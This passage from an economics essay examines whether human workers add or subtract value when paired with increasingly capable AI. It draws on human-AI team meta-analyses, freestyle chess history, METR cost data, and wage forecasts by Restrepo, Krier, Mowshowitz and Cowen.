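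But the objection begins at the last row, where the machine does every step better. The person has all ten hours for a single step and still does it slightly worse than the machine. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, draws the same distinction for the whole economy. Automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, while automating all of them lowers it. (The last row ignores the machine time that the person frees, which made the difference between gain and loss in the earlier O-ring example.)

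Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, find a similar limit when people help machines that get stuck. They assume that AI is stronger than people in one kind of knowledge and weaker in another. As AI improves where it is already strong, it stops asking for help with problems that no person could solve, so human help is useful more often. But once AI is stronger in both, it can solve every problem a person can, so asking for help only wastes time.

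### Buyers who want a person

Susskind points out that buyers often care who did the work, while the arguments so far assume that they care only about the result. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. For a while there was reason to think such teams could beat a machine playing alone, but Susskind says it is no longer clear that the person adds anything. Yet ordinary chess between people is extremely popular. A player's marginal product may be zero or negative for a team that wants the best move but high for an audience that wants to watch people play.

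Susskind gives other examples of work that people value partly because a human does it, including making furniture by hand, comforting the dying, and sentencing in court. If buyers value the person's involvement enough, AI may lose its advantage in quality, and the objection's first premise then fails for that work. Susskind doubts that all such preferences will last. Few patients would still insist on a human doctor if machines became far better at diagnosis. Moral reasons for keeping a human judge could last longer, but only among people who think the judge should be human no matter how good a machine's verdicts are.

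Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026) bases a broader defense on what people buy. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and demand for labor disappears only if none of that spending reaches human workers. If AI takes over 85% of the economy and human labor accounts for at least 30% of the value of the rest, labor's share of all income is at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two percentages he assumes. If labor's share today is about 60%, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold for total pay to stay the same at a 4.5% share.

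Albrecht offers evidence that the taste for human work is real. In one experiment, people valued human-made art 44% more when they learned that others could not buy it, compared with 21% more for AI-made art. Albrecht also takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new goods that compete for the same money. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market, but its share fell below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it.

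Albrecht accepts that a person who barely improves on what AI produces alone doesn't justify a human wage. Customers' preference for human work can raise what that person adds, but not equally for everyone. Chess fans pay to watch the best players, while most players earn nothing. Elder care, which Albrecht expects to grow, could employ many more people, and a client who wants company may not mind if the carer is slow.

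## Evidence from human-AI teams, and the forecasts at stake

### Experiments that also test AI alone

Most experiments on working with AI compare people who use it with people who don't. To find out whether the person adds anything to the AI, researchers also have to test the AI by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

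That second average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The objection's premise is that AI is better at everything, so −0.54 is the relevant figure.

One study in the pool gave similar participants the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. A firm that added a person to its AI would get four more hotel reviews wrong in every 100, which would be a loss even if the person worked for free.

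Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new experiments appear. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, but the pattern is the same.

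| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that also tested AI alone | 106 | 54 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss of 0.35 is uncertain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the analysis and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Comparing the team with the better of two noisy scores also biases the result slightly against the team. On the other hand, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used much weaker AI than today's.

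Stronger AI should make the unfavorable case more common. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an OpenAI test based on real tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time.

Individual trials show how the average comes about. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

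In a 2025 trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which Tawil also describes, single employees with AI did as well at product innovation as teams without it. That suggests AI can replace a colleague, but nobody tested the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the remaining employee was still useful.

Adding AI can also slow down a human worker. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, partly because they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. A year later, according to METR (2026), people reported that AI roughly doubled their productivity, though METR advises caution about such self-reports. If the reports are even partly right, better AI turned a net loss of productivity into a net gain within about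 a year.

### Freestyle chess

Before these experiments, the favorite example of human-machine teamwork was freestyle chess, in which players may use any help they like, including chess programs. Tyler Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over* discussed it at length as a model for future work. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outplayed both the best humans and the best machines in tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The players reported that they had learned where their program was weak, even though it played better than they did.

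The evidence from the games is more mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan used a newer program to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the newer program's choice of move, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by the size of their errors. The teams probably did have an advantage, but a smaller one than the legend suggests.

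It was also shrinking. In *What are humans still good for?* (November 2013), Cowen reported a discussion among players who thought people might no longer improve on the programs in ninety-minute games. People still helped in correspondence chess, where a player may have a day for each move, but they had not helped for some time in games lasting a minute or less. Cowen expected a "flip point" at which even the most talented players would have a zero or negative marginal product.

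Chess is unusually informative because a team has one clock, so every minute the person spends thinking is a minute the team can't use later. Few other tests count a person's delay against the team in this way. As the programs improved, the person also needed longer to find anything the programs had missed. Cowen applied this to ordinary jobs with the example of someone who helps a program read medical scans. This person adds value for thirteen years, but needs more time for each improvement and one day becomes a zero marginal product worker.

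Correspondence chess suggests how much people can add to a program when time is almost unlimited. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Players could use engines in the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022. According to a post in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. When everyone has a superb program and days to consult it, people can add very little, but they also do little harm, since a sensible player can accept the program's move. A person's product falls below zero when their time is costly or when they wrongly overrule the machine.

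*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that as machines improve, the human contribution may shift from choosing moves to directing increasingly independent programs, rather than disappear. That is possible, but Shoresh gives a reason to doubt it. He simulated teams made up of a strong chess program and a second program that imitates human play, and found that the combination could in principle beat either program alone. Such a team needs a way to decide which program to trust in each position, and Shoresh trained a neural network that did this better than the expert he compared it with. The human style of play was therefore useful, but the team didn't need a human to play or direct.

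### What the experiments leave out

In Noah Smith's example, the doctor sees the patient without the AI, so that the AI can do engineering. Very few experiments test an arrangement like this. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision, so the AI still did the whole job and the person saved it no time.

The hotel reviews show how much this matters. Suppose a firm has 200 reviews to check but only enough AI capacity for 100:

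| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI checks 100, nobody checks the rest | 73 |
| AI and a person check the same 100, nobody checks the rest | 69 |
| AI checks 100, the person checks the other 100 | 128 |

The same person reduces the firm's correct answers by four in a team and adds 55 when working separately. The real gain is smaller, because if half the reviews are fake, a coin toss would get 50 of the person's reviews right. If the firm had enough AI capacity for all 200 reviews, the AI would get 146 right and the firm would have no use for the person. A poor team result is therefore evidence against giving people the final decision on the AI's answers, but it doesn't show whether they should have separate work of their own.

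Some evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labor did better, relative to the stronger partner, than teams without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways.

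Most of the experiments also count correct answers but not the time and money spent getting them. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) urged researchers to report both, along with the consequences of different kinds of error. Counting workers' wages and the time others spend on them would weaken the case for employing people. But a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth employing if they catch the rare mistake that would kill a patient.

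### What AI costs compared with a person

If a person takes over a task from AI, the saving depends on what the AI would have cost. METR has measured the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Calculations from its data up to about early 2026 suggest that a model that succeeds at a task near the limit of its ability costs roughly 3% of what a person would. The percentage did not rise as models took on longer tasks.

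If that ratio held for other work, an employee earning $50 an hour would save the firm about $1.50 an hour in AI costs. Two minutes of attention from a colleague on the same pay would cost more than that. Supervision by AI would also be cheap, but human mistakes would do as much damage as before, and the firm would have to weigh that damage against a saving of $1.50 an hour.

The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that AI will stay cheap. He sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most advanced AI agents is rising exponentially. If costs grow faster than the length of the tasks AI can do, these agents will become less competitive with people. Ord calculates the hourly cost by dividing the largest budget a model needs by the length of task it completes half the time. A critic objects that this assigns the cost of the hardest tasks to much shorter ones. The objection is a good one,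 but the 3% figure is also biased, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks mostly involve software and are "cleaner" than real work, which usually requires dealing with other people and has no automatic score.

In a test METR published in July 2026, people were still the cheaper choice for harder, open-ended work at larger budgets. The test compared them with AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, to speed up the training by 1%. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Agents achieved more than people on budgets below their horizon but less on budgets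 above it, because they soon ran out of improvements they could find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that stronger models were already available, so the horizons are probably longer now.

### Forecasts that depend on the objection

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects people and AI to keep working together for another 10 to 20 years. He thinks this period will end only once there is plenty of compute, no bottlenecks remain, nobody wants anything specifically human, and AI is so far ahead that a person "adds negative value/gets in the way". The last of these four conditions is the negative-marginal-product objection. Krier reasons that a person keeps a comparative advantage as long as a human and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. This test, like the one David Oks proposed, measures a person's net marginal product, not their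 comparative advantage.

Under Krier's other conditions, people who fail this one could still work where compute is scarce, or for customers who want a human. He accepts that AIs building an underwater theme park for people might prefer to keep people out of the construction.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the period could last 10 to 20 years but thinks Krier's conditions for its end are too strict. Demand for human work doesn't have to reach zero before most people are out of a job. In more and more places, Mowshowitz argues, teamwork could stop paying sooner than people expect, because involving slow humans is not cheap, and the number still needed may be very small. He expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the period, as AI takes over new jobs before people can retrain for them. (All this assumes that people stay in control of AI, which he doubts.)

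The team experiments give Mowshowitz some support, since people already lower the quality of some work that AI does better. But they don't support any particular date, because they measure performance on single tasks, while his forecast also depends on how fast firms reorganize and how much separate work remains.

### Forecasts that do not

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about wages by leaving integration costs out. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

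X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. Human labor can only add to the total, so nobody can have a negative marginal product.

Once AI does all the work that is essential for growth, a person's wage equals the value of the compute they save. If it takes 5 units of compute to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $4 elsewhere, the hourly wage is $20. People whose work AI doesn't do earn less than this, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work. As compute grows, the wage stays at $20, but labor's share of income falls toward zero. If 100 such workers share an economy with 1,000 units of compute, they earn a third of all income. With a million units, they earn 0.05%.

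Integration costs lower the wage in the model. If supervising each hour of human work takes h units of compute, the wage becomes $4 × (5 − h), which is $8 when h is 3 and minus $4 when h is 6. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare Restrepo's argument to the idea that a superior being would still trade with ants because its own time is valuable. But Restrepo's model leaves out the difficulty of communicating, which Katja Grace gives as the reason people don't hire ants.

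Another of Restrepo's arguments survives this change. He shows that total wages can't fall below their level before advanced AI, because people could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before. They would have no AI supervision there, and so none of its costs. But Restrepo admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. In his model, then, integration costs could keep people out of AI firms, but could not keep them out of work altogether unless other resources were also scarce.

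Cowen, who coined the term "zero marginal product workers", is also optimistic about jobs. He told a conference in New York in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He does expect it to change most jobs, and thinks lawyers and consultants may lose status while physical presence, charisma and skill with people will count for more. This fits what he wrote about chess and medical scans, where a person becomes useless in one job but can still be useful in others.

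Cowen also expects change to be slow because government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which he estimates make up 40–50% of the US economy, will take a long time to adjust. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth only from 2% to 2.5%. Many of these employers face little competition, so even if the objection is right, a university could keep staff for years after it would do better without them.
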